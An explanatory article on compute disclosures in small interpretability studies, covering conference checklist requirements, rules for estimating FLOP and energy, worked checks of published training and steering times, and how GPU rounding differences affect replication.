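# Reporting compute in small interpretability studies: hardware, run time and energy

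## What is a compute disclosure, and who asks for one?

Interpretability research studies which signals inside a trained AI model carry a piece of information and which produce a given behaviour. Small groups, and sometimes single researchers, do much of this work on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which most AI models train and run. A compute disclosure is the part of a paper that states the hardware, time, memory and sometimes energy that the experiments used. Readers need it to work out whether they could repeat the study and to judge how much trial and error lay behind the result. Several large AI conferences now require authors to answer questions about it.

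Take an imagined experiment. A researcher trains six small networks on the internal signals of a language model with a billion parameters, then tests what the networks have picked out. The appendix of the paper could read:

> We used one GPU.

Or it could read:

> We used one NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory. Each of the six training runs took 5 hours and used at most 31 GB. The tests took 4 hours in total. Pilot and failed runs, which do not appear in the results, took another 26 hours, so the project used 60 GPU-hours. All runs used 16-bit numbers. The card drew an average of 240 watts, measured by its built-in sensor, so the project used 14.4 kilowatt-hours.

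A stranger who reads the short version learns little except that the work needs no cluster. "One GPU" may mean a gaming card or a data-centre card with several times the memory, used for an evening or for three months. Someone who owns a 24 GB card can see from the long version that the training will not fit as described, and that they must change the set-up or rent a bigger card. Someone with the same A6000 can set aside 34 hours for a repeat and knows that the original author needed nearly twice that to reach the result. A reviewer who wonders whether six runs are enough can see that a seventh would have taken five hours.

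Some authors do write disclosures this full. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026), a medical AI study rather than an interpretability one, takes its hours from the cluster's job accounting, which counts every GPU that a job holds. One training run took 4.2 to 5.6 hours on three A6000 cards, or 12.7 to 16.9 GPU-hours. A test of one training setting took 23.5 GPU-hours, and the pilots before it took 48.4. The paper gives total GPU-hours, including pilots, for each of five GPU models: 279.6 on the A6000, 12.3 on the A100, 10.2 on the RTX 4090, and separate figures for two others. It rightly doesn't add these totals together, since different models do different amounts of arithmetic in an hour. Even this disclosure has no figure for energy.

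### The terms

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, hoping that each feature matches something a person can name. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it learns to imitate one component of the model by producing the component's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder does this across several layers. Activation patching requires no training. To find which activations cause a behaviour, the researcher replaces chosen ones during a run and checks whether the behaviour changes. The six networks in the imagined experiment could be SAEs, and the tests could be activation patching.

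In a single-GPU study, each experiment fits on one GPU at a time. Wall-clock time is the time a run takes from start to finish. A GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour, so three GPUs running together for five hours use fifteen GPU-hours and five hours of wall-clock time. A GPU counts as occupied even while it waits for data. Peak memory is the most GPU memory a run occupies. It determines whether the run fits on another GPU, and it can be much lower than the capacity of the GPU used. Exploratory runs are preliminary, failed or discarded runs that do not appear in a paper's results, such as the 26 hours of pilots and failures above.

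A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers measure a run's total arithmetic in FLOP, and chip makers state a GPU's peak speed in FLOP per second. Many authors write FLOPS for the speed and FLOPs for the total, so the two abbreviations may differ only in whether the "s" is capitalised. Utilisation is the speed a run achieves, in FLOP per second, as a share of the GPU's stated peak.

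Rated power is the maker's power limit for a GPU, in watts; actual draw is usually lower. A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and power conversion, and its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity on a given grid, and it varies widely with the power source. In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning*, Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020) give a median of 820 grams for coal and a mean of 24 grams for hydroelectricity.

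### Why hours, FLOP and kilowatt-hours do not convert

GPU-hours record how long someone held the hardware, FLOP how much arithmetic it did, and kilowatt-hours how much electricity it drew. Authors sometimes treat these as interchangeable measures of "compute". To get from hours to FLOP, a reader needs the peak speed of the card and the utilisation:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

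Suppose a card has a peak of 100 trillion FLOP per second. Ten GPU-hours come to 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 40% utilisation, but only a quarter as much, 3.6 × 10¹⁷, at 10%. A reader who is told only "ten GPU-hours" can't tell which figure applies. The peak also depends on the number format, because a modern GPU usually does far more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones. This is why the imagined disclosure includes the number format.

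Converting run time to kilowatt-hours requires the average power draw. People often multiply the hours by the rated power instead, but Henderson and colleagues point out that this assumes full utilisation and ignores the computer's main processor (CPU). Converting FLOP to energy is harder because it requires both the speed the run achieved and the power the card drew at that speed. Henderson and colleagues measured the energy use of image classifiers and found that FLOP counts were often uncorrelated with it. This is partly because a GPU also uses energy to move data in and out of memory, which a FLOP count leaves out.

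CVPR, the main annual conference on computer vision, warns authors that software libraries count FLOP differently. Some libraries report multiply-accumulate operations, each of which combines a multiplication and an addition and so equals about two FLOP. An author who overlooks this will misreport the count by a factor of about two, regardless of hardware.

For a small study, hours on a named GPU are the easiest figure to record. A reader can use them to calculate the FLOP total, given the utilisation and number format, and the energy use, given the average power draw. The hours can't be calculated from a FLOP total alone.

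### Where the demand came from

The first concern behind compute disclosures was energy. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the power use and carbon emissions of several large models for natural language processing (NLP). They asked authors to report training time and how sensitive their results were to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before a run. Schwartz and colleagues made similar proposals in *Green AI* the same year and suggested FLOP as the guiding measure of efficiency. Henderson and colleagues wrote that these early estimates gave some understanding of the impact but could be inaccurate, especially for experiments that rely heavily on both CPU and GPU.

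They sampled 100 papers from the 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, and found that only one had measured energy. They suspected that researchers left out energy figures partly because the numbers are a nuisance to collect, so they wrote experiment-impact-tracker, software that records power during the run and generates a standard appendix. They used it on the experiments in their own paper, which consumed 24.344 kilowatt-hours and emitted the equivalent of 8.021 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or about 330 grams per kilowatt-hour. The same work on a cleaner grid would have emitted much less, which is a reason to give the energy figure as well as the carbon figure.

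A separate argument for reporting compute was about scale. Soon after GPT-4 was released in 2023, the research institute Epoch AI published an appeal, *Please Report Your Compute*, in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Epoch AI checked the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS in 2021 and found that none stated its compute unambiguously, for example as the number of FLOP used in training.

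Under the standard behind that finding, a paper that named its GPU and gave its hours in full would still have failed, because *Please Report Your Compute* does not accept training time and hardware as a substitute for a FLOP count. It acknowledges that FLOP are hard to count, since profilers, the programs that measure a run while it happens, sometimes overcount or undercount. As a fallback, it recommends estimating FLOP from the model's architecture, or else from the hardware's performance and the training time, and stating the number format.

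Several of the reasons in the appeal concern very large models: forecasting new capabilities, seeing who can afford to train such systems, and giving regulators a threshold to work with. A set of SAEs trained on one card has little bearing on any of these. Reproducibility, another of the reasons, does apply to interpretability, but someone repeating a study first needs to know the hardware and run time, which the appeal treats as insufficient. The recommended figure, the FLOP of the final training run, also fits activation patching poorly because patching involves no training. The case for reporting FLOP is therefore strongest where authors compare methods across different hardware. For someone deciding whether to repeat a single-GPU study, FLOP is less important than hardware and run time.

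### What the conferences ask in 2026

The conference checklists grew from the reproducibility movement more than from either of these appeals. When NeurIPS (2021) introduced its paper checklist, it acknowledged that some of the wording came directly from an earlier machine learning reproducibility checklist. In an early template, NeurIPS asked for the total amount of compute and the type of resources in one line, but the current item is longer.

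In its 2026 template, NeurIPS asks whether the paper gives, for each experiment, enough information on computer resources to reproduce it. The guidelines under the question break this down:

- the type of worker (CPU or GPU, and whether it sat in an internal cluster or with a cloud provider), with the relevant memory and storage;
- the compute for each individual run, and an estimate of the total;
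- whether the full project needed more compute than the experiments in the paper, for example because of preliminary or failed runs.

The wording leaves gaps that matter for small studies. An author can answer the request for memory with the card's capacity, 48 GB in the imagined case, without reporting that the run peaked at 31 GB. NeurIPS also asks whether there were exploratory runs beyond those reported, and an author can answer without giving a number. *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) answers "Yes" to the whole item and notes that it leaves out the compute used in preliminary development.

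NeurIPS also does little to enforce the compute item. It rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, and reviewers use the answers as one factor in their evaluation. But answering "No" with a proper justification is acceptable and generally not grounds for rejection. In its guidelines, NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not take a "No" well on two other items, which cover the accuracy of the paper's claims and whether others can reproduce its main results, but it gives no such warning for the compute item.

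The *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, used by ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, asks in item C1 for the number of parameters in the models, the total computational budget (for example, in GPU-hours) and the computing infrastructure. The NeurIPS item does not ask for the parameter count, but it is useful because an interpretability paper has two sizes to report, that of the model under study and that of the SAE or transcoder. However, ACL Rolling Review does not ask for the compute of each run, so a reader who wants to repeat one experiment out of ten may find only the total.

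The larger difference concerns exploratory runs. ACL Rolling Review wants the budget to cover all experiments, including those that never led to a result in the paper, and tells authors without exact records that an estimate "is better than nothing". This is more demanding because it requires a quantity, while NeurIPS asks only for an acknowledgement. The penalties are similar. A negative answer is acceptable with a justification, but authors who systematically give neither a section reference nor a justification face rejection without review.

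Neither item covers energy use. This is a little odd for ACL Rolling Review, which lists an earlier NLP reproducibility checklist among its sources. Version 1.2 of that document, the *NLP Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), let authors report a total budget, an average runtime or an "estimated energy cost", but the current item omits the energy option. The ACL checklist now mentions environmental impact elsewhere, as one example of a potential risk that authors might discuss, and illustrates it with the training of huge models. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics similarly tells researchers to consider whether their work will produce substantial amounts of greenhouse gases, but doesn't request a measurement. An author using one GPU could reasonably conclude that neither passage applies to their work.

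For 2026, CVPR required every submission to include a separate Compute Reporting Form. Only the hardware section and a closing verification were compulsory. The other sections had fields for GPU and CPU hours or FLOP, and for total development compute, including a line for failed experiments and debugging. These fields covered exploratory work in more detail than either checklist, but authors could skip them. The completed form for Lundqvist's 2026 workshop paper, for example, lists one A100 with 80 GB and no hours.

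CVPR wanted the data from its form to study disparities, such as whether authors with more hardware get better scores from reviewers. It kept the answers from reviewers and area chairs so that the answers could not influence decisions, and the organisers promised to delete the link between form and paper six months after the conference. The organisers can learn about the field from the answers, but someone who wants to repeat a paper still depends on what the paper itself reports. CVPR also plans to use the data to estimate environmental impact, although the form has no field for energy and the hours needed to estimate it are optional.

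## Where does the computing time go in an interpretability experiment?

In most interpretability experiments, a researcher loads a trained model, runs text through it to collect activations, and may train SAEs or transcoders on them. The researcher then runs causal tests using either activation patching or steering. In steering, the researcher adds or subtracts a feature's direction in the activations and looks at what the model then writes. Finally, a second language model labels the features, usually through a paid online interface (API), and the researcher scores the result on benchmarks. In the studies below that report hours for both training and evaluation, evaluation took longer.

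### Loading the model and collecting activations

Loading copies the model's parameters from disk into GPU memory. A model with 2.6 billion parameters occupies 5.2 GB in 16-bit numbers and twice that in 32-bit numbers. A disk that reads 500 MB per second loads the 16-bit version in about ten seconds, so loading time rarely matters unless a script reloads the model for each of hundreds of short runs. The parameters normally stay in GPU memory throughout the experiment, so peak memory can't fall below their size.

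To collect activations, the researcher runs text through the model once and keeps the numbers that appear at a chosen layer. This is a forward pass. For each token (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives the first cost rule:

FLOP for a forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text, so the rule undercounts for long documents. It overcounts when the code stops at the layer of interest, because the later layers never run.

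Disk use depends on whether the researcher saves the activations. Saving them takes space equal to the number of tokens, times the number of activations per token at that layer, times the bytes per number. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large public collection of SAEs, puts the storage for 8 billion tokens at one position in a 9-billion-parameter model at about 100 TiB (one TiB is about 1.1 terabytes). Storage for every position in that model and its 2-billion-parameter version came to about 17 PiB, more than 170 times as much.

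A small group can avoid storing activations on disk by generating them as training needs them and then discarding them. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that this makes it possible to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model with a single A100. It estimates that storing the activations instead would require about 2 TB of space and a disk that reads at least 500 MB per second. But if a group trains several SAEs separately at the same position, the model has to generate the same activations again for each one. Training the SAEs in parallel on the same batch avoids this repetition, but they must then all fit in memory at once.

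### Training SAEs and transcoders

Training costs about three times as much per parameter as a forward pass. After the forward pass, a backward pass computes how the error would change with each activation and with each parameter, and each of those calculations costs about as much as the forward pass itself. For a dense SAE, one whose code multiplies through every feature even though most come out as zero, the rule is:

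FLOP for training ≈ 6 × SAE parameters × tokens

The example here is an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on 500 million tokens at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2.6 billion parameters. At each layer, the model's activation for a token is a list of 2,304 numbers. The SAE has one matrix that turns this list into features and another that turns the features back into a list, so it has about 2 × 16,384 × 2,304 = 75.5 million parameters. The times below assume an NVIDIA A800 running at 40% utilisation. Lenovo Press lists the card's peak as 312 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit format.

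| Step | FLOP | Time on one A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations, full forward pass | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 hours |
| Collect activations, stopping halfway | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 hours |
| Train one SAE | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.5 hours |

Collecting the activations takes about eleven times as much compute as training the SAE, or nearly six times as much if the code stops the forward pass at the middle layer. A paper that reports only the compute for training the SAE would therefore leave out most of the total. The ratio depends on the SAE's width. With sixteen times as many features, training would take 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than the full forward pass.

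Saving the activations in this example as 16-bit numbers would take 2.3 TB. Reading them from a disk at 500 MB per second would take 77 minutes, so the GPU would be idle for more than half of that time. *Gemma Scope* describes the same bottleneck on a larger scale. Training one SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model without delays required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk. The project had several training jobs share one buffer, so that each read from disk supplied data to all of them.

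Training an SAE with Adam, a common training algorithm, requires memory for each parameter, its derivative and two running averages. In 32-bit numbers this comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 GB for the SAE in the example.

The training rule also applies to transcoders, but a transcoder needs both the input and the output of the component it imitates, which can double the storage. Cross-layer transcoders are much larger because features in each layer contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. A 26-layer model needs 351 output matrices, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. With the same number of features per layer, the cross-layer version has about seven times as many parameters. Anthropic has published estimates of the compute that cross-layer transcoders require.

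### Checking a published training time

The example has nearly the same set-up as a real study. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between how understandable an SAE's features are and how well it works for steering. Thirty of the SAEs were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, in five designs at six levels of sparsity, with 16,384 features each. Each run used about 500 million tokens, and training all 30 took 17 hours on two A800s.

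If both cards worked throughout, the study used 34 GPU-hours, in which the two A800s could do at most 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If Wang and colleagues had collected the activations afresh for every SAE with full forward passes, the 30 collections and 30 training runs would have needed 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than twice that limit. Stopping at the middle layer lowers the total to 4.6 × 10¹⁹, or 120% of the limit. Leaving out the model's embedding table, which a run looks up rather than multiplies through, lowers it further to just under 100%, which no real training run gets close to.

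With one shared collection, the total falls to 9.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10 = 9.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and utilisation falls to a plausible 25%. So if the published hours and token counts mean what they appear to mean, the activations must each have been used for more than one SAE. Wang and colleagues don't mention sharing activations.

Their other figures give some idea of how it might have worked. The 30 SAEs took 8.7 GB on disk, roughly the size of their parameters in 32-bit numbers, so this figure can't include terabytes of saved activations. Peak memory was 20 GB, but training all 30 together with Adam would need about 36 GB in 32-bit numbers, before counting the language model. Training them in groups, for example one design at a time, would fit in 20 GB. Collecting activations five times instead of 30 would put the utilisation between 35% and 52%, depending on where the forward pass stopped.

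The 17 hours might instead cover one group of SAEs rather than all 30, or "each run" might mean a run that trained several SAEs at once, in which case those SAEs would have shared activations. The times for the other models don't settle which reading is right. Thirty SAEs on Qwen-2.5-3B took 37 hours, more than twice as long as on Gemma-2-2B, although by the rules the two sets need about the same amount of arithmetic if activations are shared. Something other than arithmetic must have slowed the Qwen runs, but the hours alone aren't enough to identify it.

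A reader who repeats this check also has to choose the right peak speed. NVIDIA gives 623.8 trillion FLOP per second for the 40 GB version of the A800. This matches the doubled figure that Lenovo Press lists for sparse models, whose parameters contain zeros in a fixed pattern. SAEs are sparse in a different sense and don't get the speed-up. With the doubled peak, 30 separate half-length collections would come out at 60% utilisation, and the problem would be easy to overlook.

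### Patching and steering

Patching can require millions of forward passes, because the direct method takes one per site and prompt, where a site is a single activation or feature. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied whether Gemma-2-2B chooses a later word in advance and then writes towards it. They estimated that testing every feature in every layer at every token would take about 4.2 million tests per prompt, based on 26 layers, 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens. Those three numbers multiply to about 42 million, so the printed estimate appears to be ten times too low.

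Even with one forward pass per test, 42 million tests on a single 100-token prompt would need about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than eight times the compute needed to run 500 million tokens through the same model. The total depends heavily on how a site is defined. The SAEs in this study allow 32 active features per token in each layer. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so an exhaustive test that only switched features off could skip the inactive ones and finish in about 83,000 passes.

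Gradient-based attribution avoids most of these runs. The basic version, attribution patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. The backward pass gives the slope of the result with respect to every activation at once, and multiplying each slope by the size of the proposed change estimates the effect of that change. The method assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is often only roughly true. Nainani and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten points between the original value and the replacement. It needs about ten times as many gradients, which is still far fewer than millions of tests.

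The researchers ran their study on four A40 GPUs and reported 250 GPU-hours in total. Attribution took about 10 of these, across all prompts and generated tokens, and steering took the other 240. Attribution had narrowed the search but still left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and token for each predicted token. They then kept only the combinations that pointed to a word later in the output and merged them into clusters of about 50, so that one steering test covered a whole cluster.

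Steering is slow because each test makes the model write new text, often at several steering strengths. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the parameters from its memory. A 2.6-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers requires reading 5.2 GB per token. The read takes about 2.7 milliseconds at the memory speed Lenovo Press lists for the A800, while the arithmetic for one token would take under 0.02 milliseconds at peak speed. The GPU spends nearly all its time moving data, so the FLOP rule badly underestimates the hours. Generating many texts together helps because the GPU can then use each read for all of them.

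Wang and colleagues' steering tests are an extreme case of run time exceeding the time needed for arithmetic. For each SAE, they steered with 100 features at six strengths on ten instructions, which gives at most 6,000 texts of up to 128 generated tokens each. An A800 at peak speed could do the arithmetic for generating them in about 13 seconds. The reported time is 15 hours per SAE, or about nine seconds per text. Small batches could explain much of the difference, as could waiting for GPT-4o mini, the outside model that scored each text in three ways. The published figures don't separate generation time from scoring time.

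At 15 hours each, the 30 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B would need 450 hours of steering tests, compared with 17 hours of training. Steering had a peak memory use of 10 GB, half the 20 GB used in training, so the tests would fit more easily on a small GPU but take far longer. The scoring fees were about $5 per SAE, or $450 for all 90.

### Labelling and evaluation

In automated labelling, a researcher gives another language model examples of text on which a feature is active and asks for a short description. To test the description, the model uses it to predict which of several new examples activate the feature. Wang and colleagues took about 8 minutes per SAE to do this for 1,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. At the same pace, labelling all 16,384 features in one SAE would take a little over two hours.

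The GPU does little of the work in automated labelling. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the labelling time depended mostly on how quickly OpenAI's API responded. The time and fees therefore grow with the number of features and the length of the examples, and a faster GPU barely helps. The job still uses GPU-hours if it holds a GPU while it waits for responses. Researchers can avoid this by saving the examples, releasing the GPU and sending the requests from an ordinary computer.

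Evaluation covers everything else that scores an SAE, such as how well it rebuilds the activations or whether a few features are enough to detect a topic. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of such tests, reports times for a 16,000-feature SAE on Gemma-2-2B, measured on one RTX 3090. Its table lists 110 minutes of tests per SAE, plus 152 minutes of preparation, such as saving activations, that can be reused for other SAEs. The text beside the table gives 65 and 107 minutes instead. Both figures are lower by 45 minutes, the time listed for RAVEL, a test of whether an SAE keeps different attributes of the same thing apart, so the text appears to leave RAVEL out. For 30 SAEs, the figures in the text add up to about 34 hours, while the full suite takes about 58.

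Wang and colleagues needed about 54 minutes per SAE to run six of the suite's tests on Gemma-2-2B with their faster cards. At that rate, testing 30 SAEs takes about 27 hours, which is more than the 17 hours of training even without counting any steering.

The gap widens when researchers also evaluate SAEs at intermediate points in training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* did this for 16 SAEs, with 28 snapshots for each of four and 11 for each of the other twelve. Running six evaluations on each of the 244 snapshots took roughly 500 to 650 hours on an H100, more than any other part of the project. Each evaluation took only 20 to 27 minutes on average, so the total was high because there were so many snapshots.

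For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six types of SAE on the activations of image models and tested whether broad features such as "bird" sit above narrower ones such as "chicken". On one RTX A6000, training took about 65 GPU-hours and evaluation about 225. Most of the evaluation time was spent computing the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. They explain that the score requires comparing pairs of images across the dataset. Their main evaluation set had 500,000 images, which form about 125 billion pairs, and doubling the number of images would quadruple the number of pairs.

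Because the paper gives the formula and explains why the computation takes so long, a reader can see a way to shorten it, which would not be possible from the total of 290 GPU-hours alone. The score uses cosine similarity, which scales the lists of numbers representing two images to length one and takes their dot product. The weighted sum of these products over all pairs equals the squared length of the weighted sum of the scaled lists. A program could therefore add up the weighted lists once for each feature and get the same score without comparing any pairs. The time would then grow in proportion to the number of images instead of its square.

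### A worked check: the Jacobian lens

Some methods need neither an SAE nor millions of patches, but still require a substantial one-off computation. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in 2026, is a way to read the middle layers of a language model in terms of words. For each layer, it uses a matrix called a Jacobian, which describes how a small change in that layer's activations would change the final layer's activations. The model can already turn its final activations into words, so the matrix makes it possible to roughly translate the earlier ones too. A matrix from one prompt reflects that prompt's peculiarities, so Anthropic averaged over 1,000 prompts.

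An independent engineer measured the compute needed to fit these matrices for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, on one NVIDIA L4 GPU with 128-token prompts. The model's final layer has 1,024 activations per token, and the method needs a backward pass for each, so every prompt takes 1,024 backward passes. The engineer ran them eight at a time in 32-bit precision.

A backward pass that computes gradients for the activations but not the parameters takes about as much computation as a forward pass. The first rule for estimating compute then gives 2 × 355 million × 128, or 9.1 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per backward pass, and 9.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for 1,000 prompts. The engineer reported 8.2 × 10¹⁶, which is close for such a rough rule. At 22.4 seconds per prompt, the reported total works out to 3.7 trillion FLOP per second. This is 12% of the 30.3 trillion that NVIDIA lists for the L4 in 32-bit numbers,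 the same percentage the engineer gave.

The run times agree less well. At 22.4 seconds each, 1,000 prompts would take 6.2 hours, but the analysis reports 6.7. The longer time matches another of its measurements, 40 minutes for 100 prompts, or 24 seconds each. The longer run may have included extra work, such as saving intermediate results. The gap of about 7% matters little to someone planning a repeat, who would save far more time by using fewer prompts, since the engineer found that the matrices had largely settled after 100.

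The choice of layers also affects the time. A backward pass to an early layer goes through all the later ones, so computing their matrices too adds almost no time. The engineer's timings imply that going back to layer 4 takes about 24 seconds per prompt, while stopping at layer 12 takes about 14.

The printed cost formula contains a more serious error. It multiplies 2, a constant N of about 0.95, the prompt length, the 1,024 activations and the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts this gives about 250 million FLOP, which the L4 would finish in a fraction of a millisecond. The formula appears to omit the number of parameters. Such formulas often use N for the parameter count, but here N is a fitted constant that matches the measured ratio between the arithmetic of a backward and a forward pass. Multiplying by the 355 million parameters gives 8.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, within 8% of the reported total.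 A reader can find and correct the error because the analysis also states the card, the model, the prompt length, the seconds per prompt and the total FLOP.

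## Why does repeating a result depend on knowing the hardware and the time?

Someone who wants to repeat an interpretability study first needs to know whether they have enough memory, disk space and time to run it. If they get a different answer, they have to decide whether one of the two studies contains a mistake or the two GPUs rounded numbers differently. If they get a worse score, they also need to know how many settings the original authors tried before finding a good one. A compute disclosure helps with all of this, but it would not fix the causes of most of the failures that evaluators have found in interpretability code.

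### Whether the experiment fits

Suppose a replicator has a card with 24 GB of memory, in practice about 24 GiB, and wants to train an SAE on a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of 15.9 GiB for the parameters of one such model in 16-bit numbers, and 29.0 GiB for a model with 14 billion. The larger model therefore would not fit on the card without changes to the set-up.

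Whether the smaller GPU has enough memory depends on the SAE's width. The model's activation for each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, and training with Adam takes 16 bytes per SAE parameter. An SAE with 16,384 features therefore needs 2 GiB, which leaves about 6 GiB for activations and working memory. An SAE with 131,072 features needs 16 GiB, which brings the total to 32 GiB, too much for this GPU. If the paper reported peak memory, readers wouldn't have to do this calculation or guess the working memory.

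A replicator can often fit a job that is too large for their hardware by using smaller batches or training one SAE at a time. These changes usually make the job take longer, so the replicator also needs to know how many GPU-hours the original took. This figure is most useful when authors split it by stage. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 10 GPU-hours of attribution in Nainani and colleagues' planning study would cost $20, and the 240 GPU-hours of steering would cost $480. Someone with $50 could repeat the attribution stage and check which features it picks out, but they would not know they could afford it if they saw only the total.

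A replicator can also use the reported run time to notice that their run has gone wrong. Suppose the authors report five hours on the same card. If the new run is on track to take 40, part of the model may have spilled into the computer's main memory, or the code may be using 32-bit numbers where the authors used 16-bit ones. If it finishes in ten minutes, it may have read only a fraction of the data. This check misses many mistakes, such as patching the wrong layer, because they barely change the run time.

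### Why the same code can give different numbers

A computer rounds most fractions when it stores them and rounds again after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. A result between these two rounds down if it is below their midpoint, about 1.0039, and up if it is above.

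- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In 32-bit numbers, the two orders give the same result for this sum. Higher precision makes such disagreements smaller but doesn't rule them out. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives a more extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), where (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

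Language models mostly compute long sums. A GPU splits each sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and then combines the partial results. Software libraries choose different small programs, called kernels, to do this depending on the card and the size of the job. Cooper and colleagues point out that the special matrix units on successive generations of NVIDIA cards also round differently internally. The same model can therefore produce slightly different activations on an A100 and an H100.

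These rounding differences can change the text a model generates. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the output should be the same every time. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the outputs of two runs may have little in common from that point on.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often a model's answers change with the hardware and batch size, which is the number of texts the GPU processes together. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems under 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). For one reasoning model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers differed at some point between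 configurations in BF16, a 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit numbers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 harder problems, the standard deviation of that model's accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit numbers.

These configurations all used more than one GPU, but each of Cooper and colleagues' runs fitted on a single card. They compared the A100, L40S and H100 using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of problems, with greedy decoding throughout. In BF16, the models' text differed between at least one pair of cards for 31% to 100% of the problems in a set. They also repeated the runs on the same card with a different random seed, which shouldn't matter under greedy decoding. Up to 25% of these comparisons still differed, which they attribute to changes in how the software grouped the problems into batches.

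Thinking Machines Lab identified batch size as the main cause of varying answers from online services. A service batches a user's request with other people's, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests are waiting. LMSYS, the organisation behind the model-serving software SGLang, explains in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) that kernels split their sums differently at different batch sizes. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab says a typical forward pass contains no step where that order matters, in a passage that Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on his blog.

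The lab addressed this with kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Morph (2026), in an article also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical runs gave 80 distinct outputs with ordinary kernels and only one with the new kernels. Cooper and colleagues say the new kernels reduce the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%, and note that the results still depend on the type of GPU.

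A researcher who runs a model on their own GPU can repeat a result more easily than someone using an online service, because they can fix the batch size. With the same GPU, software and batches, a forward pass will usually repeat exactly. But the researcher has no such control over the outside models that label features or score steered texts, so some of those labels and scores will probably change in a replication even if everything on the replicator's own machine matches.

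### Which interpretability results are exposed

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Cooper and colleagues studied SAE features or activation patching, so applying their findings to interpretability takes some inference. The inference is most direct for steering, where the result is generated text.

Cooper and colleagues give a way to estimate how much of that text would change on another card. They measured the gap between the model's scores for its best and second-best tokens. At about 1% of positions, the gap was below 0.1 (in natural-log units), and the share of smaller gaps fell roughly in proportion. Changing the card moved the gap by a median of 0.063 in BF16. About 0.63% of positions were therefore close enough to flip, and a shift narrows the gap only half the time, so the chance of a flip is about 0.32% per token. The chance that a text of L tokens differs is then:

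1 − (1 − 0.0032)ᴸ

The predicted chance of divergence is about 34% for 128 tokens, the maximum length in Wang and colleagues' steering tests, and 96% for 1,000 tokens. These figures are rough because they apply the median shift everywhere. In the fuller version that Cooper and colleagues tested, the prediction was typically 1.5 times the measured divergence. Even so, a replicator learns very little from getting a different steered text from the one printed in a paper.

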